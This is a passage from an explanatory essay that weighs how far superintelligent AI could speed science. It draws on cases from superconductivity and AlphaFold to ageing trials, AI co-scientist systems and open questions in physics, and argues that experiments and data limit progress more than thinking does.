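The philosopher Margaret Morrison contrasts Anderson's position with that of the physicist Steven Weinberg, who assumed that a few laws would supply all the information we need about both the particles and the things they make up. The two positions can be reconciled, since laws may contain an answer that is very hard to extract. It may be less hard for a superintelligence, because Anderson's evidence comes from what people found difficult, and a better thinker might have found the missing inspiration in less than thirty years. But the physicists also got some help from a measurement. In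 1950, experimenters found that the temperature at which mercury becomes superconducting depends on the mass of its atoms, which strongly suggested that vibrations of the atoms were involved.

Once physicists had the higher-level theory, they quickly derived recipes from it. In 1962 Brian Josephson, then a 22-year-old student, used it to predict that a current would flow between two superconductors through a thin insulating layer without any voltage. Anderson and a colleague observed the effect within a year, and it became the basis of extremely sensitive magnetic detectors. But nobody used the theory to predict the ceramics that superconduct at much higher temperatures. Two experimenters in Zürich discovered the first of these in 1986, and decades later physicists were still arguing about how the ceramics work.

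### Choosing what can be predicted

Engineers can still design useful things, because they can choose to work with systems they are able to predict. Bridge builders use steel of known strength and leave a safety margin. In a digital chip, each circuit pushes its voltage back towards one of two values, so small errors disappear at every step, whereas in pinball they grow. Chips with billions of transistors are predictable because their designers restrict each transistor to a small part of what it can do.

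Feedback further reduces the need for prediction. A controller has to predict a system only until the next correction, and that interval can be short. One reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* maintained that nobody can control a system beyond their ability to predict it, which is true only between corrections. A player allowed to nudge the pinball after each bounce would need to predict only one bounce at a time, and could keep the ball in play indefinitely. The New Horizons spacecraft reached Pluto in 2015, after more than nine years, about a minute earlier than its controllers had predicted at launch. They had chosen a very predictable route through empty space and corrected the course along the way. Another reader, commenting on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, observed that control usually means avoiding unpredictable situations.

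A superintelligence might also know of predictable systems that we don't, and its designs might exploit them. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), by Yudkowsky, illustrates this with the example of showing an air conditioner's design to someone in 1517. That person could not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas changes with its pressure. The analogy is reasonable, but people learned how gases behave by experimenting with pumps and sealed tubes, and a more intelligent person in 1517 would have needed some of those results too.

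Engineers can't always avoid the unpredictable parts. In the early 1960s, the fuel in the F-1 rocket engine, which later sent astronauts to the Moon, sometimes burned so unevenly that it destroyed the engine. Nobody could calculate the turbulent burning, so the engineers set off small bombs inside running engines to disturb it, and altered the plate that sprayed in the fuel until the disturbances died away by themselves. After about 2,000 full-scale tests, they had a very reliable engine but no complete theory of why it worked.

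### How AlphaFold avoided the simulation

Protein folding is the best test so far of how AI gets from known laws to useful answers. The laws involved are the ones Dirac described. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it can bind to. Scientists tried for more than fifty years to predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids. In Yudkowsky's early scenario, an AI works out how to do this within hours.

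*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the Google DeepMind system that largely succeeded at predicting protein structures. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in a blind test in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

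AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without following the chain as it folds. It looks up related proteins from other species and compares their sequences. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close together. The network builds a table of how every pair of amino acids is related and repeatedly checks it for consistency. If A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be far from C. A second part of the network starts with all the amino acids at one point, moves and turns them into place, and feeds the result back in for refinement. Conventional physics is used mainly at the end, when a standard model of the forces between atoms corrects impossible bonds. Jumper and colleagues found that this step made the predictions no more accurate.

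The network learned all this from measurements. Laboratories had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins. DeepMind says the network trained on about 170,000 structures, a higher number because researchers had measured many proteins more than once. It also trained on its own most confident predictions, drawn from some 350,000 further sequences. Jumper and colleagues say that determining a single structure takes months to years of painstaking work. Even at three months each, 100,000 structures would take 25,000 years of work.

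People on both sides can cite this result. The AI found regularities in existing data that generations of scientists had missed, and it now does in minutes what used to take a laboratory months. Wolfram suspects that it found pockets of reducibility nobody knew about. But it had to learn from decades of slow measurements, because it did not derive the shapes from the laws of physics. A field with known laws but no such archive of measurements can't yet use this method.

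AlphaFold's successors also predict how a protein and a drug molecule fit together, which the search for a tumour drug requires, but they are less reliable at this. *Pearl* (2025) presents one such system and examines its errors and those of a rival, Boltz-2. Models often miss new kinds of binding pocket, or changes in the protein's shape, and place the drug in the pocket most common in their training data. Both systems made this mistake with an inhibitor of the COVID-19 virus's main protein-cutting enzyme. Many predictions within two ångströms of the correct position still missed contacts that determine how strong the drug is.

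*The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) summarises a study that tested whether such models have learned physics. The researchers altered proteins in ways that should have changed the result, for instance by replacing the amino acids that hold a molecule in its pocket, but the models often still placed the molecule there. They concluded that the models mostly interpolate between examples they have seen. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) also cites a benchmark that found a persistent bias in predictions for proteins that switch between several shapes. This weakness matters because many drugs work by holding a protein in one of its shapes.

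Protein design has gone better than these failures suggest. A tool called BindCraft adjusts the sequence of a new protein until AlphaFold predicts that it will stick to a chosen target. Its developers reported in 2025 that between 10% and 100% of their designs worked, depending on the target, so a laboratory may need to test only a handful. AlphaFold can't predict every protein accurately, but BindCraft needs only one that AlphaFold predicts well and that sticks to the target. A protein that does this in a test tube still needs several more stages of work before it could become a medicine.

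### Could molecular machines work at the first attempt?

Drexler's assemblers are the hardest case, because there is no library of measured examples. Cells prove that molecular machines are possible, since their ribosomes build proteins by following instructions. The chemist Richard Smalley doubted that machines could build much else. In an exchange published in 2003, he argued that a machine would need many tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction, and that the fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes bring molecules together without gripping each atom. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make.

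Yudkowsky and his sympathisers think a superintelligence could probably design such a machine correctly without trying anything first. They say it could build with only the few molecules whose behaviour it could calculate reliably, so it would not have to understand molecules in general. They also say it would make far fewer mistakes in long chains of reasoning than people do, and that it could order many designs at once. If each of 1,000 designs had a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one worked would be 99.996%.

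Sceptics can use the same arithmetic to argue the opposite. A machine with 1,000 essential parts, each with a 99% chance of working, works about once in 23,000 attempts. To give it a 90% chance, the designer has to be right about each part 99.99% of the time. Ordering many versions helps much less if they share a mistaken assumption, because they all fail together. Every reactor of Hanford's type would have failed this way without the spare fuel channels. Spare parts and error correction, which Drexler favours, protect against random faults but not against a wrong theory of how the parts behave.

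So the dispute depends on how accurately anyone could predict the behavior of parts that nobody has made. Predictions can be very accurate with the right material. In 2006 Paul Rothemund designed short strands of DNA that folded a long strand into squares, stars and smiling faces about a thousandth as wide as a hair. He could do this because the letters of DNA pair according to simple rules. But his shapes did not have to move or drive chemical reactions, and today's approximations are far from 99.99% reliable for machines that do. Nobody has ruled out that a superintelligence could close that gap by calculation, but no existing success in molecular design comes close to showing it.

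"First attempt" is also ambiguous, because a plan can include its own tests, with instructions for what to do after each result, so that the designer never has to see the data. That would save the time spent deciding what to do next, but not the time the tests take. A designer unsure about a thousand parts would surely want to test them separately before putting them together, however intelligent it was.

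Someone designing a machine can leave out any part that is too hard to predict, but someone designing a cancer drug has to make it work in the tumour, liver and immune system the patient already has.

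## Experiments and the time they take

So far, the only reliable way to find out whether a drug works in patients is to give it to them and wait. Kelly based his case against the view that an intelligence explosion would quickly solve science's open questions on delays like this. He coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, and in his essay on The Technium he traces that belief to "a confusion between intelligence and work".

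Kelly imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who hopes to live long enough for such an AI to cure death. Not much would happen the next day, Kelly says. The AI could read everything ever published about ageing and still not know how a cell ages, because nobody has done the necessary experiments. Those would take days, months or years, because cell metabolism takes time. A computer might simulate a cell's processes faster than they happen, but researchers would have to check the simulation against real cells at normal speed.

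Kelly concedes that AI would speed up science, perhaps by a lot, so his argument rules out only instant discoveries. He also assumes that a cure for ageing would need "many generations of experiments". Each generation may well take a long time, but how many are needed depends partly on who plans the experiments.

### Amodei's five limits

Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the complexity of some systems, constraints from humans, and the laws of physics. The outside world includes cells, animals, hardware, existing software and conversations with people. Human constraints include laws on clinical trials and people's unwillingness to change their habits. He thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.

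He says that speed, data and complexity are related in biology. Thousands of things happen in a cell at once, so it is hard to measure one in isolation, and each attempt can take days or weeks. He still expects AI to make biology progress ten times as fast, because he thinks more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things. He believes more talented researchers could make such discoveries at ten times the present rate.

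One of his examples is the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which comes from an immune system in bacteria. Biologists had known about that system since the 1980s, but he says they took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general.

This only partly supports him. In 1987 biologists noticed odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA without knowing what they were for. In 2005 several groups compared the stretches between the repeats with databases and found that some matched viruses. A better reader of the databases might have seen that sooner. But it took experiments to show in 2007 that the sequences protect bacteria from viruses, and to find in 2011 a second RNA molecule that the cutting enzyme needs. Researchers turned the system into an editing tool in 2012, and they could not have done so without the earlier results.

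In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter doubts that anybody can be confident that most of the limits Amodei describes have no way round them. The commenter argues that AI would put far more intellectual labour into finding one than civilisation has ever spent on any topic. This objection is fair for limits that come from a particular laboratory method, but it is weaker when the question is itself about time, such as whether a treatment keeps people alive for twenty years.

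### Ten rounds or three

The total time depends on how long one experiment takes, how many can run at once, and how many have to follow one another. Serial experiments are those that must come one after another because each depends on the result of the last. If a project needs n serial rounds, with a months of thought and b months of testing in each, it takes

T = n(a + b)

Suppose there are ten rounds, each with six months of thought and six months of testing.

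| | Rounds | Thought per round | Testing per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People working as now | 10 | 6 months | 6 months | 10 years |
| Instant thought | 10 | none | 6 months | 5 years |
| Instant thought and better-chosen experiments | 3 | none | 6 months | 18 months |
| The same, with a faster test | 3 | none | 2 months | 6 months |

Instant thought only halves the time, to five years. Choosing the experiments better then cuts that to eighteen months, although each experiment takes as long as before.

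The difference between faster and better thinking is even greater when thinking takes up little of the schedule. If each of ten rounds takes one month of thought and eleven of testing, instant thought saves ten months out of ten years. Better thinking that also cuts the rounds from ten to three saves nearly six and a half years more.

The formula doesn't include the number of experiments that can run at once. Fifty laboratories can work on fifty problems side by side, but each problem still needs its own rounds. This explains why Amodei, in his essay, is open to the idea that AI could deliver 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years, yet is very sceptical that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one. A vast number of projects might run in parallel, but he expects each to need some minimum number of rounds to learn what nobody can deduce, and few rounds fit in a single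 year.

There is little evidence about how far better reasoning would reduce the number of rounds of experiments. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) cites a study in which a model learned from old laboratory records, including failed experiments, and recommended conditions for making new materials. Its recommendations worked 89% of the time, while conditions that people chose from experience worked 78% of the time. The model therefore needed an average of 1.12 attempts for each success instead of 1.28, or about an eighth fewer. The chemists were already doing well, so the model had little room to do better. There is far more room for improvement in medicine, where about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, but nobody has yet shown that AI can reliably identify the drugs that will succeed.

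### Running experiments side by side

Experiments can run in parallel instead of one after another if none depends on another's result. Suppose one of 1,000 molecules kills tumour cells, and each test takes three days. A chemist running tests one after another could test a mixture of 500, keep whichever half contains the right molecule, and continue halving, which would take ten rounds, or thirty days.

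The chemist could instead number the molecules from 1 to 1,000 in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepare ten mixtures at the start. A molecule goes into the first mixture if its first digit is 1, into the second if its second digit is 1, and so on. After three days, the pattern of mixtures that killed the cells gives the number of the molecule. Both methods use ten tests, but the second needs only one round. The second method can go wrong if several molecules work, if some cancel others out, or if 500 of them together poison everything. Sorting out such results takes more thought, but the method is still worthwhile for anyone who can do that extra thinking quickly.

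Researchers can sometimes also save time by running follow-up experiments before they know which one they will need. If an experiment has two possible results, they can run it alongside the follow-up to each result, completing two rounds in the time of one with three experiments. Doing ten rounds in pairs takes 15 experiments and half as long as doing them one by one. Doing all ten at once takes 1,023 experiments. This doesn't work if the follow-up needs something that the earlier experiment produces. For example, to find out what kills the tumour cells that survive a drug, researchers first have to grow the surviving cells.

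### What Yudkowsky and Soares reply

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the objection that experiments take time. They accept that faster thinking would not by itself shorten the wait. But they expect minds that think thousands of times faster than ours to notice what they are waiting for and work to shorten the wait.

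They suggest several ways to do this. A superintelligence might find the answer in old data, or use a simulation, as some robots do when they learn to move. It might think of a faster test that is about as reliable, or run many quick but unreliable tests in parallel. It might do several experiments at once and separate the results afterward, as with the ten mixtures. It might build a better instrument, such as a bacterium that responds to radio signals and produces every drug the superintelligence wants to try. Or it might take its ten best guesses and build something that works whichever of them is true.

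An unsigned answer page, *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, says that nanometre-scale experiments can be extremely fast because nothing has far to travel. It also suggests that a superintelligence could survey all the routes to a technology and take the one that needs the fewest experiments, even if people would have chosen another.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer the Human Genome Project as a precedent. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using improved methods. This is good evidence that people can speed up a measurement by concentrating on it. But laboratories could read most stretches of the genome in parallel, without waiting for others to be finished. The machines of 2003 also could not read the most repetitive 8% or so of the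 genome, which researchers completed only in 2022.

Their other precedent is general relativity. They say it took eight years for anyone to test the theory on new data, but that this delayed nothing because careful thinkers already knew from Mercury's orbit that it was right. The eight years make sense only if we count from 1911, when Einstein predicted that the Sun's gravity bends starlight by half the amount he later calculated. Astronomers set out to test his prediction at an eclipse in 1914, but the outbreak of war stopped them. A successful measurement would have contradicted him, and might have led him to rework his equations sooner.

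Engineers have also built devices that work whether or not a theory is correct. In 1977 they launched a navigation satellite whose clock could run with or without the correction that Einstein's theory requires. Doctors can't hedge as freely, because a pill with a separate drug for each of four explanations of the pancreatic tumour would also have the side effects of all four.

### Waiting for cells and mice

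How well these ideas work depends on what the experimenters are waiting for. These are rough times for a single result:

| Experiment on | Does a cancer drug work? | Does a treatment slow ageing? |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in a dish | about 3 days | up to a year |
| Mice | 1 to 3 months | 2 to 3 years |
| People | 1 to 5 years | 5 years to decades |

Cancer cells in a dish often divide every day or two, and almost every suggestion in the supplement helps with experiments on them. A laboratory can use CRISPR to switch off a different gene in each of millions of cells, grow them all in one flask, and see two or three weeks later which cells have died out. A single experiment can test nearly all of the roughly 20,000 human genes to find those that a pancreatic tumour depends on. Ding describes an experiment on protein stability that produced about 776,000 usable measurements.

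Simulation has not yet saved much time. In 2012 researchers at Stanford University published the first computer model of an entire organism, a bacterium with only 525 genes. They needed measurements from more than 900 papers to build it. Their computers took about ten hours to simulate one cell division, roughly as long as the real bacterium takes to divide. Computers have become much faster, but a human cell has nearly forty times as many genes, and biologists have not measured most of what a complete model would need.

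Laboratory mice live for two or three years, so testing whether a drug lengthens their lives normally takes about that long. An American research programme found a shorter test partly by accident. It had planned to give mice the drug rapamycin from early adulthood, but its staff took so long to put the drug into a stable form of food that the mice were 20 months old when treatment began. In 2009 the researchers reported that the age by which 90% of the mice had died was 14% higher for females on the drug and 9% higher for males. Starting with old mice saves well over a year. A laboratory can also keep a colony of old mice ready, so that most of the waiting is over before anyone proposes a drug to test.

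Experiments on shorter-lived animals finish sooner, but their results are a less reliable guide to what happens in people. A laboratory worm lives about three weeks, and in 1993 biologists found that changing one gene doubled its lifespan. Changes to related genes in mice have lengthened life by much less. Experiments on worms can therefore identify many candidate genes, but researchers still need mice to find out which ones affect lifespan in mammals.

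Monkeys are better stand-ins for people, but studies of their aging take longer. In the late 1980s two American teams began feeding rhesus monkeys less than usual to see whether they would live longer. In 2009 a team in Wisconsin reported fewer deaths from age-related diseases, and in 2012 a team at the National Institute on Aging reported no gain in survival. The teams later compared their data and attributed much of the disagreement to different diets and starting ages. The normally fed monkeys in Wisconsin ate as much as they liked of a sugary diet, which may have made the restricted monkeys look healthier by comparison. A superintelligence might well have foreseen that problem and planned one study that gave a clear answer, but it would still have had to wait more than twenty years for the monkeys to grow old.

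### Trials of ageing in people

Even with the fastest human trials of recent years, design took only a small part of the total time. Moderna settled the sequence for its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later. The main trial had 30,000 volunteers and ran until enough of them had fallen ill to show whether the vaccine worked. Of the 196 cases in the final analysis, 185 were in the placebo group. With twice as many volunteers, the same number of cases would have accumulated in about half the time.

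Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved such vaccines in about two months. But in Moderna's trial, volunteers had two injections 28 days apart, and the researchers counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second. Those six weeks would have left less than three weeks of the two months for the earlier safety trials and everything else.

Amodei also argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so doctors need huge studies to measure the benefit. A standard formula in medical statistics agrees with him. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect on survival, a trial that gives the drug to half its volunteers has to continue until the number of deaths reaches about

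31 / (ln h)²

where h is the death rate with the drug divided by the death rate without it. A drug that halves the death rate needs about 65 deaths, and one that lowers it by a fifth needs about 630.

A drug against ageing would be hard to test quickly because even a superb one would have a small effect at first. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. Suppose a drug makes 70-year-olds age at half the normal speed, and that 2% of people their age die each year. After a year, the people taking it have aged only six months less than the rest, and there have been about 2% fewer deaths among them. A trial would need about three million volunteers to detect that difference. Over ten years the difference grows to about a fifth, and a little over 2,000 volunteers would be enough. Running more tests in parallel can therefore shorten the trial, but finishing in one year instead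 of ten would take more than a thousand times as many volunteers.

Researchers can shorten the wait by counting diseases as well as deaths. TAME, a proposed trial of the diabetes drug metformin, would follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years. Measuring ageing in a blood sample would be even faster. Amodei guesses that the most important requirement may be a reliable marker of this kind, one that a drug can improve only by slowing ageing.

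Nobody yet knows which marker of ageing to trust. About 220 people took part in a two-year trial called CALERIE, in which the diet group cut their calories by about 12%. In 2023 researchers checked the volunteers' blood with three "clocks" that estimate ageing from chemical marks on DNA. One indicated that ageing had slowed by 2 or 3%, and the other two showed no clear change. To find out which clock is right, researchers have to follow treated people until they fall ill or die. Trusting the wrong marker can be deadly. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often come before sudden death. A trial later found that patients on the drugs died more than twice as often as those on a placebo.

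Still, researchers need to validate a marker only once. A superintelligence could use one long trial to check dozens of possible ageing clocks, then run many short trials with the best of them. The first trustworthy result about human ageing might take ten years, and the next hundred results might take only a few more years.

### More ideas than the laboratories can test

Scientists already use AI widely, and some say they wait for experiments more than before. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown (Hall, 2026, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*).

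The researchers found these scientists through online panels, so the sample may include too many frequent users of AI. Most of the researchers work at Google, Google DeepMind or MIT FutureTech, and the others at universities, so a company that sells AI to scientists had a large part in the study. The findings that experiments hold AI back are not especially flattering to Google, so they are a little easier to believe.

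The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. According to Hall, 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. That could take two of the seven hours and still leave a useful gain. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports, from an interview with Mihai Codreanu, that nearly a quarter of all the scientists named physical experiments or data collection as their main constraint. In the physical sciences and engineering, the share was closer to a third.

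The backlog can grow even while science speeds up, as it would if AI tripled the number of ideas and laboratories tested twice as many as before. Codreanu also told Gamble that the study did not examine how good the untested hypotheses were, though he suspects many are worth considering. If most are poor, the backlog matters less than its size suggests.

*Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), examined more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a special ChatGPT plan. It found a similar pattern of use, with reading and writing accounting for over half of the average scientist's messages. In the study's survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but people who have signed up for ChatGPT are probably more hopeful than other scientists.

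### Co-Scientist, Robin and the enzyme

Two AI systems that propose hypotheses, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, are the best-known attempts to speed up experimental biology by choosing better ideas. Co-Scientist uses a group of language-model agents that suggest, criticise and rank hypotheses. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes Co-Scientist's most famous success. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of antibiotic-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. In 2024 he described the problem to Co-Scientist, and within two days it returned five explanations. Its top-ranked explanation was his team's unpublished answer, that pieces of bacterial DNA acquire tails from viruses and use them to enter new species.

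The system may have had a large hint, because *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that it had been working with a 2023 paper by Penadés's team that already described such DNA taking tails from viruses. Penadés could recognise the right answer at once only because his team had done the experiments. If they had started with the idea, they would presumably have skipped many of those experiments but would still have had to do the ones that confirmed it.

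Co-Scientist has also chosen drugs that people then tested. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, or scarring. He picked two and the system picked three. In tests on living human liver cells, neither of his helped, while two of the system's picks blocked the scarring and helped the cells regenerate. The result is encouraging, but the test was very small. If the two drugs that worked had been a random pair from the five, both would have been among the system's three picks 30% of the time.

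Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) retells a case from the journal *Nature*. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked Co-Scientist how to attack MYC, a protein that runs out of control in most cancers. She and a colleague first spent almost an hour correcting the system, because it had mistaken the drug's target for the drug. Overnight it read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected all but one, which surprised her colleagues. Some weeks later she ran the request again with the time and budget limits of a doctorate added, and the system found no viable hypothesis.

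Robin is an AI system from FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco that launched a commercial spin-off in November 2025, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026). FutureHouse used Robin to look for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs on cells, then Robin analysed the results and suggested more drugs to test. Its best candidate, ripasudil, came from the second round. Doctors in Japan already used ripasudil to treat glaucoma.

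In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Blekhman grants that Co-Scientist and Robin did in hours reading and analysis that would take people weeks or months. A reader of his essay points out that Robin had proposed tests on fresh retinal cells with real debris, but the laboratory used a standard cell line and tiny beads because they were available and quicker. A trial in patients would take far longer; the main trials of one recent drug for advanced dry macular degeneration lasted two years.

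A dispute in September 2026 shows how hard it is to tell how much time AI has saved. Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, in The New York Times, reports that a Copenhagen group says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, some of the slow work was done before Claude contributed anything, much as it was for Penadés.

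### Automated laboratories

If experiments limit how fast science advances, AI companies have a reason to build laboratories. Google DeepMind says that it, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are among the companies investing in automated laboratories, and the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a national network of them. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that these laboratories suit only some fields, are expensive and are at an early stage. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automation works mostly for some chemistry experiments and is much harder for experiments on animals.

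Within those limits, a few systems already repeat the cycle of designing, running and learning from experiments with little human help. Ding describes one called SAMPLE, which designs proteins, makes them, measures them and uses the results to choose the next ones. Another, CAMEO, searches for better materials and chooses some measurements for the information they might provide, even if they aren't expected to give the best result. Robots can work at night, start a new round as soon as the last one ends, and run more experiments in parallel.

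Blekhman thinks the companies understand the problem better than their publicity suggests. He describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, got its experimental protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby, much as a lab might keep old mice ready for an ageing study. A day may be long enough to learn whether a molecule reaches a mouse's bloodstream, but not whether a tumour comes back.

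Blekhman also calculates that if reading and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing them 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the project still needs the same experiments. If better hypotheses halved the number of rounds of experiments, they would save about half the project's time, even if thinking took up little of it. His argument is strong against tools that only read and write faster, but much weaker against a system that makes better choices. There are still too few results from Co-Scientist and Robin to show whether these systems make better choices.

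Many of the delays on his list have little to do with biology. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award. Approvals for work with patients, animals or protected data can take many months more, and so can legal agreements between universities. In the ten-round example, a scientist who needed a new grant before each round would spend at least ten years waiting for money, twice as long as the experiments would take.

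## What the open questions about the universe lack

A question may stay open because the right idea, calculation or measurement is missing, because the record of what happened no longer exists, or because people disagree about what would count as an answer. Physicists who want to know how gravity fits together with quantum theory can't do the obvious experiment, however much money they have, and people who study consciousness disagree about what an experiment could show. A superintelligence might supply missing ideas and calculations just by thinking, but how far that would take it varies greatly among five of the best-known questions.

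### Gravity and quantum theory

In general relativity, space and time are smooth. Quantum theory describes the other known forces using probabilities and discrete jumps. Physicists rarely need both theories at once, and they can combine them approximately by treating gravity like the other forces. They then calculate that quantum effects change the attraction between two objects a metre apart by about three parts in 10⁷⁰, far too little to measure.

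The approximation fails when particles collide at around 10¹⁶ TeV, the Planck energy. (One TeV is roughly the energy of a mosquito in flight.) The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, collides protons at 13.6 TeV, about a quadrillionth of the Planck energy. With magnets of the same strength, a ring that reached the Planck energy would have a circumference of about 2,500 light-years.

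Physicists already have candidate theories for what happens at that energy. In string theory, every particle is a vibration of a tiny string, and in loop quantum gravity, space comes in indivisible pieces. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), by a theoretical physicist who has helped train AI models, argues that physicists lack the evidence to choose between such theories. An AI could add another candidate, perhaps a better one, but someone would still have to test it.

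The existing candidates for a theory of quantum gravity are unfinished. String theorists have not shown which of their theory's enormous number of solutions, if any, describes our universe, and no one has shown that loop quantum gravity reproduces general relativity at everyday scales. A superintelligence would have many calculations to do before it needed an experiment, and it might also find that a concept was missing.

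### Dark matter

Astronomers know roughly how much dark matter there should be. Stars orbit within galaxies too fast for the gravity of the visible matter to hold them, and the faint glow left over from the Big Bang has the pattern expected if there were about five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter. But astronomers don't know what dark matter consists of. The possible masses for a single piece of it span nearly ninety orders of magnitude, from particles far lighter than an electron to black holes heavier than the Sun.

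For decades the most popular candidate for dark matter was a heavy particle that occasionally bumps into an atomic nucleus. The LUX-ZEPLIN experiment (LZ), about a mile underground in South Dakota, uses seven tonnes of liquid xenon to look for such collisions. Its main result, published in 2025, is that a proton or neutron presents a target area of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ cm² to a dark matter particle about 43 times as heavy as a proton. That area is some 10²² times smaller than the proton itself. The limit is about 20,000 times stricter than the best one in 2007, and physicists still haven't found the particle. In December 2025 LZ also reported signs of neutrinos from the Sun, which look almost exactly like light dark matter particles and will make the search for those particles harder.

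Thinking could help more with another dark matter candidate, the axion. Physicists have to tune an axion detector, rather like a radio, to one possible mass at a time. If one account of the early universe is right, theorists can in principle calculate the axion's mass from the amount of dark matter, but supercomputer simulations by different groups have given answers from about 40 to more than 500 microelectronvolts. A correct calculation might save many years of tuning, but experimenters would still have to detect the axion, if it exists.

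### Dark energy

In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is that empty space has energy that doesn't thin out as space expands. This dark energy would make up nearly 70% of all the energy in the universe, although a cubic metre of space would hold only as much of it as the energy in three or four hydrogen atoms. A simple estimate of its density from quantum theory is too high by about 120 orders of magnitude, so physicists probably lack a concept.

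They also lack a measurement, because dark energy may be changing. Cosmologists describe it by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, and often write

w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

where a is the size of the universe compared with today. If the energy of empty space is constant, w₀ is −1 and wₐ is 0. In March 2025 the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona reported results from more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. Combined with the Big Bang's glow and a catalogue of exploding stars, these gave a w₀ of about −0.75 and a wₐ of about −0.86. If dark energy were constant, a discrepancy this large would turn up by chance about once in 37,000 times.

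Later that year, astronomers recalibrated the brightness of the same exploding stars, and the odds against a chance result fell to about 700 to one. Physicists usually wait for odds of more than a million to one before they claim a discovery. A superintelligence might have noticed the calibration problem sooner, but correcting it made the answer less certain. Astronomers need to observe more galaxies and exploding stars to reach a million to one.

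These are the plans for the main instruments that could help with dark energy, dark matter and gravity:

| Instrument | What it could reveal | Planned dates |
|---|---|---|
| DESI | Whether dark energy changes | Observing until 2028 |
| Euclid space telescope | Whether dark energy changes | Survey until about 2030 |
| Roman Space Telescope | Whether dark energy changes | Launch by May 2027 |
| Rubin Observatory, Chile | Dark energy, and how dark matter clumps | Ten-year survey, into the mid-2030s |
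| Upgraded LHC | Rare particles and the details of the Higgs boson | 2030 to 2041 |
| XLZD, a much larger successor to LZ | Heavy dark matter particles | 2030s |
| LISA, a gravitational-wave detector in space | How gravity behaves near giant black holes | Launch in 2035 |
| Future Circular Collider | New particles too heavy for the LHC | Electrons in the late 2040s, protons in the 2070s |

The Future Circular Collider would have a circumference of 90 kilometres, according to Slashdot. CERN's member states still have to approve it, and its proton collisions would be fourteen orders of magnitude below the Planck energy.

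### Many theories and too little data

Amodei gives particle physics as an example of a field in which more intelligence may not help, because it has many theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

The LHC's record supports him. Quanta (2026) reports that physicists spent billions of euros on it, partly hoping to go beyond the Standard Model. They found the Higgs boson, the last missing piece of that theory, but nothing that would replace it. Many rival theories survived because their supporters could suppose that the new particles they predicted were too heavy for the LHC to make.

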